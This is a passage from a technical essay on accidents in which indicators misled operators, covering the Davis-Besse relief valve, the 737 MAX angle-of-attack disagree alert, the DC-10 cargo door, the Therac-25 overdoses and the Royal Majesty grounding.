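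Two other indicators misled the crew that night. A burned-out bulb made the operators think they had not regained control of a feedwater valve, when it had opened slightly and was passing water. The alarm panel also did not show why the steam-line valves had closed. The utility, Toledo Edison, later concluded that a false safety signal had closed them and then cleared within seconds. The operators had suspected the system that sent the signal, but its alarm lights were off when they looked.

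### Why nobody read the monitor

The acoustic sensor seems to have worked. According to plant records, its signal was below 20% of full flow seven seconds after the operator began to close the block valve, as expected if it was tracking the leak.

The NRC team mostly blamed the monitor's location. Its meters were three inches tall and unreadable from the operator's station. But the same panel had red and green lights driven by the acoustic signal, and the team noted that the operator could have seen those by turning his head. Distance is a weaker explanation for why he didn't check the lights. He already had a green light in front of him and a level gauge that agreed with it, so he probably saw no reason to check the monitor. Toledo Edison had added a better indicator but left the worse one at the operator's station. Connecting the acoustic signal to the lights at that station would have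 solved both problems.

Even the better lights needed some interpretation, because they showed green whenever the signal was below 22% of its full-flow value. If the signal had been proportional to the flow, a valve of this model could have leaked the equivalent of about 55 gallons of water a minute while the light stayed green.

Training had mixed effects. NRC staff later attributed the operator's quick action to crews having learned to be alert to relief valves after Three Mile Island. This is plausible, since the 1977 crew at the same plant took about 20 minutes to shut the block valve and the Three Mile Island crew took more than two hours. But the operator's trust in the pressurizer level also came from simulator training, and one event can't show how much of the improvement was due to training.

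Shutting the block valve protected the plant and did not depend on the right diagnosis. It takes seconds and is easy to reverse, so an operator who sees the pressure falling can reasonably do it while still believing that the relief valve is closed. The 1985 team concluded that the position instruments were "not an important factor" in dealing with the event. Reopening the block valve was riskier because it was safe only if the relief valve had closed. The monitor could not have shown beforehand whether it had, since the pipe was quiet either way. It could have shown any renewed leak as soon as the block valve opened, but only to someone watching it.

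The NRC then considered whether plants should have a block valve that closes automatically. Its staff decided against it, partly because operators had acoustic monitors, summary displays and a heightened awareness of stuck valves. Davis-Besse gave this argument little support, because the operator there had not used the monitor and the summary display was broken. The staff argued more convincingly that a false signal could close the block valve just when the plant needed the relief valve open. The crew at Davis-Besse had come close to needing it open.

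Nobody found out why the valve had stuck, even after Toledo Edison took it apart. Before that night, it had not operated for more than two years and nine months. EPRI had tested relief valves under many conditions but opened the valve only once in each test, whereas this one failed on its third opening. The NRC's *Issue 70*, which took over the question of reliability, notes that EPRI had done only limited testing of block valves, the type that had stopped the leak.

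### The summary display and an assumed error rate

After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required a *safety parameter display system*, a screen that shows a plant's most important safety readings together. Davis-Besse had two of these displays, of different makes, and both were out of service before the event began. Each had a separate but similar fault in the data link between the control room and its computer, so having two makes did not help. The system failed so often that the operators did not depend on it, and NRC rules did not require it to be working.

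Its absence mattered more for the steam generators than for the relief valve. Once both generators were dry, the emergency procedure required the crew to start *feed-and-bleed* cooling, in which pumps force water into the reactor while the relief valve lets hot coolant out. Under the procedure, a generator was dry if its pressure was below 960 psi and falling, or if it held less than 8 inches of water. The control room had no recorder to show the trend in pressure, and the level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, so 8 inches was near the bottom of the scale. The crew did not realize that the generators had met the definition. The shift supervisor was also reluctant to release radioactive water into the reactor building, and he expected the emergency pumps to return to service soon. The pumps returned after about 12 minutes without feedwater.

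In 1988 NRC staff considered setting reliability requirements for these displays. A 1985 survey of six plants had found two without a working display, although both had reported meeting the requirement. At three others the displays were out of service too often, and at some plants they could mislead operators.

The staff adapted a contractor's model of a single emergency task, using the high-pressure pumps to get water into the core after normal cooling has failed. The model covered only the accident sequences in which that task matters, so its "affected" core-melt frequency is only part of the total. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

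| Summary display at a pressurized-water reactor | Estimated chance that the injection task fails | Affected core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| None, or out of service | 0.22% | 1.04 |
| Working and accurate | 0.04% | 0.21 |
| Misleading | 1.75% | 8.76 |

On these figures, a good display cuts the affected risk to a fifth, and a misleading one multiplies it by more than eight. Both results depend on assumptions about operator error. In the model, the good display lowered the chance that operators would miss an alarm about approaching boiling from 1.3% to 0.01%, and gave them another opportunity to catch a skipped step. For the misleading display, the staff multiplied several error rates by 100, including those for overlooking alarms, misdiagnosing the event and skipping procedure steps. They based that factor on their judgment of how badly a faulty screen might confuse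 a crew, not on observations of crews using one.

The estimate still shows that the case for such displays depends largely on what share of them mislead their operators, which nobody had measured. If the figures were right, putting a display in every plant would do more harm than good once that share exceeded about 10%. If a misleading display only doubled the affected risk, the threshold would be about 44%.

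NRC staff assumed that a quarter of plants had misleading displays and that the rest had displays that did not work at all, and described this as conservative. Fixing the misleading displays accounted for nearly 80% of the radiation exposure they expected to prevent. They gave the issue medium priority and noted that it would have kept that ranking even if no display misled anyone. A later review of 57 reactors found that many of the displays fell short of the existing requirements. The NRC sent those findings to the plants in 1989 and closed the issue without adding new requirements.

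### Why owners of boiling-water reactors objected

The rule on valve indication also applied to boiling-water reactors, in which water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. In December 2004 their owners asked the NRC to relax the rule. The BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004) argued that the separate monitors were costly and unreliable and had no identified safety benefit.

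The argument depends on how this type of plant responds to an open relief valve. The valves are on the steam lines and discharge into a large pool of water. If one sticks open, the reactor loses some pressure and power, the feedwater controls replace the lost water, and the pool warms up. Operators can follow this on gauges for vessel pressure, vessel water level and pool temperature, and they shut the reactor down if the pool gets too hot. In some accidents, relief valves are opened deliberately because the low-pressure pumps can't inject water until the pressure has dropped. At a pressurized-water reactor, an open relief valve can interrupt the flow of heat to the steam generators and, as at Three Mile Island, make the water level misleading.

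The owners said that if a monitor at one plant wrongly showed no flow during an emergency depressurization, the operators might open more valves than they needed. They said this would do no harm, and that the operators could tell from the falling pressure that enough valves were open.

This is a good engineering argument, though it came from companies that stood to save money. The plants' risk models did not include the monitors, so the owners could not calculate the effect of removing them. The older operating record gives the owners some support. Renberger had counted about 53 unintended releases through such valves at boiling-water reactors by 1980, before most plants could have had the new monitors, and none had significant consequences.

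Replacing a set of acoustic monitors with the same kind could cost more than $400,000, including labor, and expose workers to radiation inside the containment. One plant spent over $2.5 million on a different system after poor experience with its acoustic monitors. Much of the expense came from requiring the equipment to survive the heat, moisture and radiation of an accident. In 1980, Renberger had objected to the strictest version of such standards, warning that it would be too expensive and would keep acoustic monitor technology from advancing. By 2004, owners were having trouble finding replacement parts that met the rules.

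Renberger had nonetheless wanted plants to have direct indication. Several owners planned to keep their monitors because they were useful in normal operation, but wanted permission to treat them as ordinary commercial equipment. Other owners intended to remove theirs.

The NRC had already relaxed part of the rule. During the 1990s, a broken monitor could force a plant to shut down, but the agency repeatedly let plants with failed monitors keep running. It then left the monitors out of its standard operating conditions for these reactors, so plants that adopted the new conditions no longer had to shut down over a faulty one. In the 2004 report, the owners asked the NRC to lift the remaining design standards as well. The report does not include the agency's answer.

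## The missing angle-of-attack disagree alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on October 29, 2018, and March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The first fell into the Java Sea and the second hit the ground near Addis Ababa. On both aircraft, an angle-of-attack sensor gave a false reading, and software responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. A second sensor on the other side of the aircraft gave a different reading. Boeing had specified a cockpit message to alert pilots to such a disagreement, but it could not appear on these two aircraft.

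### One vane and the software that relied on it

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wings and the aircraft loses lift, which is called a stall. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two sensors, one on each side of the nose. Each sensor has a vane that swivels to line up with the airflow and two electrical devices, called resolvers, that measure how far the vane has turned.

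Each vane sends signals to several systems, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Lion Air report from Indonesia's transport safety agency. One resolver feeds the computer that controls the *stick shaker*, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The other feeds a unit that uses the angle to correct the airspeed and altitude on that side's display and also passes the angle to a flight control computer. An error in the left vane's readings can therefore set off a stall warning, distort the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, and send a wrong angle to the automatic flight controls, all at the same time.

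Boeing added the *Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System* (MCAS), a function in the flight control computers, so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The two flight control computers alternated running MCAS from flight to flight, and each used only the angle-of-attack vane on its own side.

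Boeing originally limited each MCAS command to 0.6° of stabilizer movement. It raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speed. The stabilizer could move at most 4.2° nose-down, so two uncorrected commands were enough to reach the end of its travel.

The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensed angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully rebalance the aircraft each time. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the stabilizer from moving nose down. Boeing suspended that protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work even when a pilot was pulling back.

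### A standard alert behind an optional gauge

A *disagreement alert* warns that two sources that should match do not. On the MAX, the words "AOA DISAGREE" were supposed to appear on both pilots' main displays when the two angle-of-attack vanes differed by more than 10° for more than 10 continuous seconds. The alert worked only in flight, because the vanes are unreliable when the aircraft is standing still. Boeing had made it standard on the previous generation, the 737 NG, in 2006 after a customer asked for it, and intended it to be standard on the MAX too. A separate gauge that showed the angle itself was optional, and fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had one.

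*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites records from Boeing and its software supplier, Rockwell Collins, that show how the alert came to depend on the gauge. Collins wrote the display software to Boeing's specification. In January 2014, a joint review produced a Boeing requirement that tied the alert to the gauge. Collins noticed in June that the written requirements did not settle whether the alert should depend on the gauge, and asked Boeing to clarify them. Boeing answered in November that it should not, and in early 2015 Collins delivered software that worked that way.

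In May 2015, Boeing reported a different fault. When one side had no valid sensor signal, the display was supposed to show a failure flag, but the disagree alert could also appear, even though there was no second valid reading to compare. Collins fixed this in July by making the software check that the gauge was on the display before it showed the alert. On an aircraft without the gauge, that check always failed, so the alert never appeared.

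Boeing retested the software, confirmed that the flag problem was gone, and closed its report on July 29. The retest evidently did not include sending two conflicting angles to a display without the gauge, which would have revealed the new fault. Four years later, Boeing (2019) publicly described the link as a feature of the software "delivered to Boeing". This was accurate, but Boeing did not mention that it had once asked for the link and had later tested and accepted the software that restored it.

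### What Boeing found in 2017

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, approved the MAX in March 2017, and airlines began flying it in May. In August, Boeing's tests showed that the alert worked only on aircraft with the gauge. After a review, the company decided that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe. It postponed the correction to a software update planned for 2020, when it expected a larger model, the MAX 10, to enter service. An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, agreed to the delay.

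Some Boeing employees wanted to tell the airlines about the fault. One wrote to a colleague on October 5, 2017, that pilots needed a bulletin "to let them know what they may be missing". The colleague preferred a routine service notice, because Boeing did not consider the fault a safety issue and pilots had no special procedure for it. Boeing drafted the notice but never sent it. John Hamilton, chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told Congress in 2019 that he was not sure why the company had not notified its customers.

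Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the fault. In August 2018, a year after the discovery, it issued a manual for Lion Air's MAX aircraft that described and pictured a working alert. By November, the alert could not appear on about 200 of the roughly 250 MAX aircraft that airlines had received.

Boeing told the FAA about the defect only after the Lion Air crash. On November 6, 2018, it sent pilots a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings that listed the disagree alert among the possible signs, "if the AOA indicator option is installed". The FAA repeated the condition in an emergency directive the next day. A careful reader could have worked out that most aircraft lacked the alert, but the wording made the alert sound like part of an option that an airline had chosen not to buy. Press reports made the defect widely known at the end of April 2019, and Boeing published its explanation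 on May 5.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing moved up its work on software to correct the missing alert, and the FAA certified the software on February 25, 2019. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft that crashed on March 10 did not have a working alert. When the FAA grounded the MAX three days later, Boeing had delivered only one aircraft with the new software.

### Two sensors and no comparison

At Three Mile Island, operators took a light that showed a command to a valve as evidence of the valve's position. On the MAX, MCAS acted on a sensor reading, not a command. Its estimate that the nose was too high was reasonable given that reading, but the reading was false, and the aircraft's other angle-of-attack vane gave a different one. The display computers already compared the left and right airspeeds and altitudes and warned the pilots when those differed. They also received both angle-of-attack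 readings, but suppressed the one message that would have told the crew that the readings disagreed.

The warnings that did work could make the false estimate more convincing. On both accident flights, MCAS and the captain's stick shaker depended on the left vane, so one bad vane caused both the nose-down commands and the stall warning that seemed to justify them. A pilot who wondered why the nose was going down could feel the column shaking and reasonably suspect a stall.

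The missing disagree alert could also mislead pilots. Its space stayed blank whether or not the vanes agreed, so a blank space was no better as evidence than the command light in the earlier valve example. KNKT pointed out that crews trained on older 737s would know about the message but not that it was missing from their MAX. They might therefore take a blank space as a sign that the two vanes roughly agreed.

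There is no direct evidence that the Lion Air pilots reasoned this way. Neither pilot mentions angle of attack in the excerpts of their cockpit recording that KNKT published. They may have ruled out the sensors because no alert appeared, or they may never have thought about them.

### The night before the Lion Air crash

The Lion Air aircraft's problems had begun with a different sensor failure. From October 26, amber flags had repeatedly replaced the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display. The left angle-of-attack sensor had an intermittent break in its wiring, and the computers could detect the missing signal as a fault. On October 28, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the sensor with a used one that Xtra Aerospace, a Florida company, had repaired.

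The replacement sensor gave a steady signal that looked valid but was about 21° too high. Unlike the old sensor's obvious failure, this error would show up only in a comparison with the sensor on the other side. On the next two flights, the flight recorder registered the 21° difference but no failure of the left sensor.

KNKT concluded that Xtra had most likely miscalibrated the sensor. The company's test instrument could introduce an error if someone left a switch in the wrong position, and Xtra had no written instructions for using it. The installation test in Denpasar should have caught the problem. It required the engineer to move the vane to the top, middle and bottom of its range and check the angle at each position. When investigators later tried the test on a sensor they had misaligned by 33°, it revealed the error. The engineer in Denpasar had not recorded the angles but said that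 the aircraft had passed. KNKT found that photographs offered as proof of the test showed a different aircraft.

That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta as Lion Air flight 043. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. At about 400 feet, a message showed that the two airspeed readings disagreed. The captain knew that the left sensor was new and had mentioned it in the crew briefing. He gave control to the first officer, then checked both pilots' displays against the standby instruments and concluded that his was wrong.

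After the flaps came up, MCAS began pushing the nose down, and the first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain recognized that the stabilizer was moving by itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect its motor. When he reconnected it, the nose-down movement returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again, and the crew adjusted the stabilizer with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight. According to KNKT, the crew took about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find this solution, and MCAS activated 12 times before they did. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, relying on a newspaper account, credits an off-duty pilot in the cockpit with suggesting it. KNKT mentions only that this pilot warned the captain that the aircraft was diving.

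After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light from the system that makes the controls feel heavier at speed. The captain did not mention the stick shaker or the disconnected stabilizer motor. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the lines that carry air pressure to the instruments, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m.

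The engineer skipped a required leak test, but that test would not have found the bad sensor. The troubleshooting instructions for airspeed and altitude disagreements called for a visual inspection of the angle-of-attack sensors but not a measurement of their angles.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

The pilots who took over the aircraft a few hours later did not discuss the earlier problems during their recorded preparations. They received almost the same warnings as the crew of flight 043. The figures for the Ethiopian flight come from early findings by Ethiopia's investigators.

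| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack readings | Left about 21° above right throughout | Left about 21° above right throughout | Normal during the takeoff roll, then 74.5° on the left and 15.3° on the right |
| Stall warning | Left stick shaker until landing | Left stick shaker for nearly the whole flight | Left stick shaker until near the end |
| Airspeed and altitude | Messages that left and right disagreed | Messages that left and right disagreed | Left values drifted away from the right |
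| Automatic nose-down commands | 12 before the crew found the solution | At least 26 | 4 |
| Did the crew disconnect the stabilizer motor? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | All 189 on board died | All 157 on board died |

On flight 610, the stick shaker started within seconds of the call to lift the nose, at about 6:20 a.m. The first officer soon reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements. The pilots then asked air traffic control, as an outside source, for the aircraft's altitude and speed. This did not help, because the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's own transponder and the speed was ground speed, which differs from airspeed.

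The captain called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, and the first officer took more than three and a half minutes to find it. MCAS first commanded the nose down when the pilots retracted the flaps. They extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS for a few minutes, though they had no way to know this. When they retracted the flaps a second time, the nose-down commands resumed. The captain countered them with the trim switches and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. About a minute before the crash, he handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trim the aircraft had needed. The first officer made shorter trim corrections and pulled on the column, eventually with 103 pounds of force, but could not stop the dive.

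The angle-of-attack vanes on this flight already differed by 21° on the runway, so a working disagree alert should have appeared about ten seconds after takeoff. That was more than a minute before MCAS first acted and about eleven minutes before the crash.

On Ethiopian 302, the two vanes agreed until shortly after takeoff, when the left reading jumped. After the autopilot disconnected, MCAS began to push the nose down. The pilots opposed it with their trim switches and then disconnected the stabilizer motor, as Boeing's November bulletin advised, but they could not adjust the stabilizer by hand. They reconnected the motor near the end of the flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff.

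### Would a working alert have mattered?

Boeing argued that the alert was "supplemental" and not needed to fly the aircraft safely. It said pilots fly by airspeed, altitude, attitude and engine power, and at high angles of attack they rely on the stick shaker and a display marker that shows how far they can raise the nose. No pilot action depended on the alert. Flight 043 gives this argument some support, because its crew identified the faulty display and regained control without the alert.

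A bad vane also corrupts several of the indications on Boeing's list. On the captain's side, it falsely set off the stick shaker and distorted the airspeed and altitude, and the nose-limit marker uses data from the same vane. The captain could discover this only by comparing instruments. The airspeed and altitude messages prompted a comparison but did not show whether the cause was a blocked tube, a leak or a bad vane. The disagree alert would have narrowed down the cause. Boeing told the committee that the alert would help pilots understand the effects of a failed sensor.

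It is less clear that a better diagnosis would have saved flight 610. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, so even a crew who knew the vanes disagreed would have had no reason to connect this with the stabilizer. The procedure for the alert listed airspeed and altitude errors to expect but no actions to take. The crew was already struggling with several warnings, and one more message might have sent the first officer to another page of the handbook. KNKT concluded that the missing alert significantly reduced the crew's awareness of the situation. That seems right, but the alert would have helped mainly by giving them reason to distrust the stick shaker. They would still have had to work out why the nose kept dropping.

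The alert would probably have been more useful to the engineer in Jakarta. KNKT reasoned that it would have appeared on flight 043 and that the captain would most likely have written it down, as he did the other messages. The troubleshooting procedure would then have required checking the sensor angles, which would have exposed the error before flight 610 departed.

KNKT's description of the procedure makes this slightly less certain. Under the entry for the disagree alert, engineers had to check the aircraft's maintenance computer for related faults and correct any they found. Some of those faults led to a measurement of the angles, but a sensor that gave a steady, valid-looking signal might not have triggered a stored fault, so an engineer who followed the instructions literally could have found nothing to correct.

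Even so, the new sensor would have been an obvious suspect, because the message would have named the type of part that another engineer had replaced hours earlier. One reason Boeing decided the correction could wait was that engineers still had separate maintenance warnings for a stuck or bent vane. But this vane could turn freely and still read 21° too high. Boeing now states on its MCAS page that the alert "prompts a maintenance logbook entry", an entry that Lion Air's engineer did not have.

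That benefit would not have helped the Ethiopian flight, because its left sensor worked normally until after takeoff. In the cockpit, though, the alert would have meant more to the Ethiopian pilots than to the Lion Air crew, because Boeing's November bulletin had by then linked false angle readings to unwanted nose-down movement and named the alert as one of the signs. An early alert might have led the pilots to disconnect the stabilizer motor sooner, when the aircraft was slower and the stabilizer was easier to move by hand. This is speculative, since they recognized the problem and disconnected the motor within a few minutes even without the alert.

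In their final report in December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators blamed the crash on repeated MCAS commands that resulted from false angle readings. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS but argued that the report gave too little weight to the crew's preparation and response. The Ethiopians suspected an electrical fault in the sensor, while the Americans thought that an object, probably a bird, had struck its vane. In either case, the readings diverged by far more than the alert's threshold.

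The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticized Boeing for knowingly delivering aircraft that did not match their approved design and for concealing this from airlines, pilots and the FAA. It made this criticism although it accepted that the alert was not critical to safety and that Boeing's handling of it "may not have directly jeopardized the safety of any aircraft".

The FAA's acting head likewise told the committee in a July 2019 letter that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design it had to work on every MAX. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that the company had made a mistake. The committee knew of no penalty, and its leaders, DeFazio and Larsen, later asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to review the FAA's failure to act.

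KNKT's most important technical finding was that MCAS could act on one faulty sensor and had no backup. A working alert would have shown the pilots that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but MCAS would have kept pushing the nose down until they intervened.

### Changes to the software and a third source of data

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both vanes. If the readings differ by 5.5° or more with the flaps retracted, MCAS does not activate and an indicator alerts the pilots. According to Boeing, MCAS can now make only one correction each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. Pilots must also complete MAX-specific training, and regulators approved new simulator sessions and manuals that cover the flight control system. Boeing made the disagree alert work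 on all new aircraft, with or without the gauge, and gave owners of older ones a way to activate it.

The new version of MCAS would have stayed off on both aircraft, because the sensor readings differed by 21° on the Lion Air aircraft and about 59° on the Ethiopian one. But comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so the pilots still have to work out which display to trust. The comparison also can't detect an error that affects both vanes equally, so the other two limits on MCAS are still needed to restrict what it can do if a false reading gets through.

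A third source of data could help with both problems. In December 2022, Congress required Boeing to add a synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system to the MAX. The system uses a computer to estimate the angle from other measurements, without a third vane. If one vane fails, the estimate can show which of the two vanes is more likely to be right. This protection depends on how independent the estimate's inputs are of the vanes.

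Under the law, new MAX aircraft must have the system starting one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and airlines must have it on their existing aircraft within three years of that certification. The law also requires a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, so that a crew would not have to fly for an hour and a half with the column shaking, as flight 043's crew did.

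## Five other accidents in which a display and the world parted

The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve rather than its position, and the 737 MAX software did not display a comparison between two sensors. Information can also go wrong at other points between a command and a display. The five accidents below, in aviation, medicine, shipping, oil refining and rail transport, each involved a different kind of failure.

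### A cargo door that looked locked

The rear cargo door of the DC-10 airliner opened outward, and cabin pressure pushed it outward in flight. An electric actuator turned four latches around rollers on the door sill. Once the latches had turned slightly past center, the pressure held them closed. A worker then pulled down an outside handle, which slid a lockpin behind each latch, closed a small vent door and switched off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had not closed, the pins were supposed to jam. The handle would then stay up, the light would stay on, and the open vent door would keep the cabin from pressurizing.

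On June 12, 1972, a ramp agent in Detroit could not close the cargo door handle on an American Airlines DC-10 with normal force, so he pushed it with his knee. This left the small vent door slightly crooked. He showed it to a mechanic, who approved the aircraft for departure. The flight engineer never saw the warning light come on. About 14 minutes after the aircraft left the ramp, as it climbed through 11,750 feet, the cargo door blew off. The cabin floor partly collapsed onto the cables that controlled the tail and the rear engine, but the crew landed safely with only minor injuries on board.

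The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the failure in *American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973). Low voltage had stopped the actuator before the latches fully closed. In a test, about 120 pounds of force on the handle closed it without engaging the pins. The force bent the mechanism enough for the end of the lock tube, which carried the pins, to touch the arm of the warning-light switch. The switch needed less than an eighth of an inch of movement. The light therefore depended on a small movement of the tube that could happen while the latches and pins were out of place.

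The vent door was meant to be a physical safeguard, but the same handle moved it, so one hard push defeated both the safeguard and the light. Even an open vent door might not have prevented the failure. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, found that a nylon baggage curtain could seal the opening up to a pressure difference of about 5 psi, and estimated that 4.5 psi would have sheared the bolts holding this aircraft's actuator.

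The NTSB recommended a locking system whose handle and vent door could not reach their closed positions unless the pins were fully engaged. The FAA drafted a mandatory order but accepted McDonnell Douglas's proposal to issue service bulletins instead, which airlines were not legally required to follow. One bulletin called for a support plate to prevent workers from forcing the handle.

On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door after leaving Paris, and all 346 people on board died. According to an FAA accident history, maintenance records listed the support plate as fitted by McDonnell Douglas, but the recovered door didn't have one. The lockpins were adjusted too short, and the warning switch was set so that the light went out before the door had locked. French investigators found that a door in this condition would close without unusual force. The worker who closed it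 reported no difficulty, so he may have had less warning than the agent in Detroit.

The FAA suspects that someone forced the handle in Paris too, but the French tests offer an explanation that doesn't require force. According to a passage from the French report, reposted in *Engines and latch TC-JAV* (2008), the shims on the part that struck the warning switch were so thick that moving the lock pins to their correct position would have damaged the switch.

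The Paris door stayed in this condition for about 65 minutes, from when it was closed until it came off. A view port in the door let workers look at the lockpins directly, but nobody used it, and its small diameter made inspection difficult. The French commission blamed the latch design, the faulty adjustments, the incomplete modification and the missed inspection, and noted that the Detroit flight had already revealed the danger. American rules later required a way to inspect such locks directly and a warning system in which a false "closed and locked" indication was improbable.

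### A radiation machine set for the wrong beam

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled cancer-treatment machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six people. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, there was no official investigation. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) is the standard account and is based on public documents.

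The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far more powerful electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved either the target or, for electron treatment, scanning magnets that spread the beam into the beam's path. A third position held a mirror that let staff line up the patient using ordinary light, with the beam off. Three small switches sensed the turntable's position.

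After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce the fault and suspected a position switch. It changed the circuit so that the computer could detect the failure of any one switch. The later accidents had other causes and, as Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) recounts, all happened with this change in place.

Two of the Therac-25 accidents happened in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. In the first, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and used the cursor keys to change the entry to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The screen showed electron treatment and then "beam ready". The turntable was correctly in the electron position, but the beam was still set for X-rays. Even an accurate sensor reading of the turntable's position could not have revealed this mismatch.

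The Therac-25 stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manuals did not explain. It also showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units requested, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The intense beam had overwhelmed the dose sensors, which gave a falsely low reading. The computer at Three Mile Island printed question marks when temperatures went beyond its expected range, but the Therac-25 displayed a believable number that made a huge overdose look like an underdose.

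At a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, the operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. The software was supposed to confirm that the turntable had moved before it allowed the beam. But it skipped this check whenever a counter was at zero, and the counter returned to zero every 256 steps. The operator pressed the "set" button when the counter was at zero. The software didn't check the position switches, which could have revealed the problem, and the beam came on with the mirror in place.

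In each case, the mismatch lasted seconds or minutes, but staff went on believing that the machine was safe for much longer. An earlier patient at Yakima developed red stripes on her hip after treatment in December 1985 but continued to be treated on the machine. Hospital staff recognized her overdose only after investigators understood later accidents. In the first Tyler accident, the patient felt the overdose immediately, but the room's video monitor was unplugged and its intercom was broken.

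Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler center, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault. Leveson and Turner attributed the accidents both to individual programming errors and to AECL's reliance on software for protection that separate hardware had provided in earlier machines. The older Therac-20 had a similar software error, but its hardware prevented the dangerous beam.

### A cruise ship that lost its satellite signal

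On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. It was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to a loose cable on the ship's GPS antenna. The ship had left Bermuda at about noon the day before the grounding. The GPS receiver first lost the satellite signal within an hour, and had lost it for good by 1:12 p.m. It then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one, the compass heading and the speed. This estimate did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west.

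The receiver signaled the change with a one-second series of chirps and displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It also had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it.

The receiver, made by Raytheon, marked its position data as invalid, but the autopilot, made by STN Atlas, did not check that mark. The two companies had interpreted an industry data standard differently, and the autopilot's designers expected a GPS receiver that had lost its satellites to send blank data or stop updating its position. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimated position as if it came from satellites, and the map on the console showed the ship following its planned route, with no warning that the position was unreliable.

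The autopilot also had an alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the GPS receiver's position differed by more than 200 meters from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning position. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both devices used the same compass and speed data. Their calculated positions drifted away from the ship's actual position together, so the alarm did not sound.

A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and showed the ship's correct position at the grounding site. The autopilot received data from both systems but could use only one at a time and did not compare them. The 17-mile error built up over about 33 hours, an average of roughly half a mile an hour. Near Bermuda, the navigator expected the two systems to agree within a mile. At that average rate, an alarm set to sound when they differed by two miles would have gone off after about four hours,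 more than a day before the ship ran aground.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. When the captain compared the chart with the console map, he was comparing two copies of the same estimate. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C twice that afternoon and found a difference of about a mile. The NTSB still concluded that the officers had not been making deliberate cross-checks.

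There were other signs that the ship was off course. In the early evening, the chief officer saw a radar target at the expected time, distance and bearing for the buoy marking the traffic lane. He did not confirm the buoy by sight, and it was probably a different one, about 15 miles from the right one. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts later reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead, but the second officer took no action. The depth alarm had been left at zero, its setting for use in port. At the normal setting of 3 meters, it might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

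The NTSB says the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, although the times in its report give about 33½. It blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training, the design of the bridge equipment and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. It also found that the officers had come to depend on the autopilot alarm, which had usually sounded during earlier GPS problems, and so paid little attention to the small letters on the receiver.

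### A level reading that fell as a tower filled

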